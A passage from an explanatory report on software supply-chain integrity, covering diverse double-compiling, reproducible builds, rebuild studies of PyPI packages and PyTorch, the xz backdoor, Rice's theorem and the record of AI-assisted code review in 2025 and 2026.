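The test doesn't require two different compilers to produce identical files, though people often object that it does. B and the original parent contain different machine code because different compilers made them. But both come from the same source code, so if nobody has tampered with them, they do the same job and must produce the same file when they compile A's source. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, it got them from a tampered ancestor. T is not descended from that ancestor, so C lacks the changes and the comparison fails.

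The method rests on three main assumptions:

- T compiles the parent's source code correctly and contains nothing that interferes with this particular job. It can be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
- The parent compiler is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.
- The programs that run the test, compare the files and fetch the source code are honest.

Under these assumptions, a match proves that A corresponds to its source code. The source code could still be harmful, so somebody has to read it.

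A mismatch proves less, because it could come from an attack, a date stored in the file, a forgotten compiler setting or a bug in T. The first step helps rule out some of the innocent causes. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, lists finding compiler defects as a second use of the method.

Wheeler later gave a formal proof and tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system, also applied the test. They used three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical files each time. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence because the three systems shared so much software.

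The method is a form of redundancy, but shared failures are less of a worry than in N-version programming, because two teams can easily make the same mistake in geometry but won't both write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

Thompson was right that reading source code is not enough, but wrong that people can rely only on code they wrote themselves. They can also rely on two compilers that the same attacker is unlikely to have corrupted. Hardware is harder to check because chips are harder to compare than files.

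### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling checks compilers, but the more common test for ordinary software is to rebuild it and compare the result with the published file. A build is reproducible if the same source code, built in the same defined environment, always gives exactly the same file. Volunteers have worked towards this since 2013, and their project, Reproducible Builds (2026), aims to let independent parties agree on whether someone has tampered with a build.

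If an attacker takes over one company's build pipeline, people who rebuild the software elsewhere can detect the tampering because their files won't match the company's. But if they and the company all use the same tampered compiler, they will all get the same tampered file. Reproducible builds therefore do not replace diverse double-compiling.

Many builds fail the test for innocent reasons. *Lila* (2026) lists dates that the build writes into the file, compilers that vary from run to run, and differences between file systems. Linux distributions have made the most progress on reproducibility. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's testing version, which becomes the next stable release, would no longer accept new packages that nobody can reproduce. Debian's testing version also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers added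 soon afterwards that some packages would need exceptions.

Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Nanni, Malka and colleagues of 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once reproduced exactly. The researchers could still build 83% of them and exactly reproduce 78%. Most failures happened because a dependency was no longer available. An auditor who wants this evidence should rebuild a package soon after its release.

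### Rebuilding Python packages

Python is well behind Debian. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular PyPI packages with two automatic tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild. They left out another 1,731 releases that contain compiled code because neither tool can build them.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
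| Identical to the file on PyPI | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Identical, as a share of rebuilt releases | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Identical, as a share of all 10,449 | 10.5% | 10.8% |

If users rejected every package that failed this test, they would reject almost all packages. Most of the differences were harmless, such as the name and version of the tool that built the package. Each package includes a list of its files' hashes, so even a tiny difference in one file also changes that list.

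The researchers' program, daleq4py, removes differences known not to affect behaviour and then compares what is left. They ran it only on rebuilds that had started from matching source code, and it classified 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent to the published package. The researchers reviewed its rules by hand, so a mistaken rule could still hide a malicious change.

A genuine provenance record can still lead to the wrong source code. For version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, Macaron followed a signed provenance record to the commit that had started the release. The project had updated its version number in a later commit, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 instead of the code that users had received.

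Rebuilding LiteLLM from source could have exposed the March attack, because the clean code on GitHub would not have produced the startup file that contained the malware. But LiteLLM is hard to rebuild automatically. Dietrich and White report that OSS Rebuild did not support the tool that builds version 1.83.13, and Macaron could not get a build tool that a 1.84.0 test release needed.

snarky.ca's *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* proposes that packages record where their source code came from and which tools built them. Companies that already rebuild packages for themselves could then report their successes to PyPI, and installers could prefer packages that somebody has reproduced. Most users would benefit without having to rebuild anything.

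### AI frameworks with compiled GPU code

Packages such as PyTorch are harder to reproduce because they contain a lot of compiled code, much of it for graphics processors. According to NVIDIA, its CUDA compiler uses random numbers in some of the names it generates. Developers can make the output identical by fixing the seed from which those numbers are computed, but each file needs a different seed.

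Debian's reproducibility tests recorded an identical rebuild of its PyTorch 2.6.0 package in March 2025, so even a very large framework can be reproducible. But Debian keeps the CUDA version in a separate package, so the result probably doesn't cover the GPU code that most AI services run.

Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes the company's attempt to rebuild PyTorch from source. Chainguard, which sells rebuilt open-source software, aimed to match the official packages' features and test results, a weaker goal than producing identical files. A complete test run took more than 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Early builds crashed partly because PyTorch's build system had included a mathematics library it found on the build machine, though no one had requested it. The tests helped find such accidents, but a backdoor activated only by a secret input could pass all of them, much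 as a backdoor in a model's weights could.

Outsiders can't rebuild some parts at all. PyTorch gets NVIDIA's CUDA libraries as separate packages, including cuBLAS, a closed-source library that multiplies matrices. Yang and Deng (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, worked out the order of cuBLAS's arithmetic from the outside and wrote matrix-multiplication programs that match its results bit for bit. An auditor could use these programs to check the library's answers, but not to find out what else its code might do.

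According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the company runs AI workloads on a system image that anyone can reproduce byte for byte from pinned inputs. Customers can therefore check that Tinfoil assembled the image as described. However, some of those inputs may be prebuilt files, and the check does not show that these files match their source code.

### The xz backdoor

All these methods compare a built file with its source code, so they offer little protection if the attacker helps write and publish that source. This happened to xz, a free compression program whose library, liblzma, is part of almost every Linux system.

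For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on xz. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. In 2022, several other accounts complained on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and pressed for a new maintainer. Many investigators suspect these accounts were part of the same operation as Jia Tan. By spring 2023, Jia Tan could change the repository directly and publish releases.

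Jia Tan released xz 5.6.0, with a backdoor, on 24 February 2024, and version 5.6.1 two weeks later. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that most Linux distributions download, so someone who read the repository could see the odd test data but not how it was used.

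The backdoor targeted the SSH server, which handles remote logins. Some distributions had modified the server to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified server loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded xz's library, liblzma. The server therefore depended on xz transitively, although it didn't need xz for logins. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine without logging in.

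Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was benchmarking other software on a development version of Debian when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time. A login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to liblzma and published a warning on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release. The backdoor had reached development versions of several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, but not their main stable releases. Nobody has publicly shown who Jia Tan was.

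| Check | Would it have found the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Version scan | Not before Freund's warning |
| Signature on the release | No, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer |
| Reading the public repository | Probably not, because the activating script was missing |
| Comparing the release archive with the repository | Yes, if someone had examined the extra script |
| Rebuilding from the release archive | No, because the rebuilt library would have had the same backdoor |
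| Rebuilding from the repository | Yes, because the backdoor would have been missing |
| Diverse double-compiling | No, because the compiler was honest |
| Waiting three days before upgrading | No |

In *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues list xz among the attacks made possible by neglecting build integrity. This is true only if build integrity requires building from the public repository. Debian built its xz packages from the release archive, so they would have passed a reproducibility test.

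Comparing archives with repositories is laborious because honest projects also add files when they prepare a release. Finding the right commit can also be difficult. Reproducible Builds describes a study by Li, Jiang and colleagues of 2,984 PyPI packages. Looking up the version tag found the right commit for 85% of them, but auditors would have had to examine more than 10.3 million commits for the remaining 15%. The researchers' tool, VCAligner, reduced this to under 65,000 by matching file contents.

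Removing the unnecessary dependency would have protected SSH even if no one had found the backdoor. The SSH server only had to send systemd a short message, which takes a few lines of code and no library. OpenSSH's developers added such code later in 2024. LiteLLM had avoided the malicious Mistral package in a similar way.

### What no program can decide about all programs

No program can correctly determine, for every possible dependency, whether it contains a backdoor. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

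No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever send out a secret key. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P while blocking everything P tries to send, and then sends the key. Q sends the key if and only if P finishes, so checking Q would tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

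The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could go through them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain word. Those are easy to answer but often less useful.

Auditors can still prove that a particular program is safe, because Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. They can also use a conservative analysis, which returns "safe" only when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise. It will fail to approve some harmless programs, but if it is built correctly it will never approve a harmful one.

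Yang and Deng's checkers for AI software compare two compiled GPU programs and accept them as equivalent only if they will always give bit-for-bit identical results. For NVIDIA's processors, the checkers read an intermediate format called PTX, so users still depend on the NVIDIA program that translates PTX for a particular chip. Dietrich and White take the same approach to Python packages, where it is also impossible in general to decide whether two programs always behave alike.

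Developers can often design systems so that they don't have to predict what a file or dependency will do. The safetensors format stores model weights without executable code, so loading a file doesn't run code from it. Similarly, an image decoder can't steal access tokens if it has no access to them.

### AI-run code review in 2025 and 2026

Language models have greatly reduced the effort needed to read code. In August 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image library ImageMagick. A person checked each report before Google sent it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors because they are relatively easy to confirm by finding an input that crashes the program.

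Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program and library for transferring data, said that more than 15% of the security reports sent to the project used to be correct. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, and Stenberg blamed much of the decline on reports that people had generated with AI and not checked. Volunteers still had to spend time disproving each one. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

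Yet some of curl's best reports also came from people using AI. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. The main difference was that someone who understood the results had chosen which ones to send. Correct reports also create work, since a volunteer has to write a fix and every user has to install it.

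These numbers mostly concern accidental flaws. A competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, came closer to testing whether tools can find deliberate ones. In its August 2025 final, automatic systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. But the planted flaws imitated ordinary bugs and were not disguised as harmless test data.

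The software company Quesma ran a harder test in February 2026. It hid backdoors in compiled programs and asked AI models to find them without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half of them, and some models reported backdoors in clean programs. Newer models may do better, although Claude Mythos missed the Starlette flaw.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a search for backdoors than in a search for ordinary bugs, because backdoors are rarer. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of malicious releases but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million releases, it would catch 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A crash can confirm a memory error, but no test that simple can confirm a backdoor, so a person may have to work out why the code is there.

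An AI reviewer also sees only what it is given. If it had read only the public xz repository, it would not have seen the script that activated the backdoor. It would have had a better chance of finding the script if it had also been given the differences between the repository and the release archive, which are few enough to check closely.
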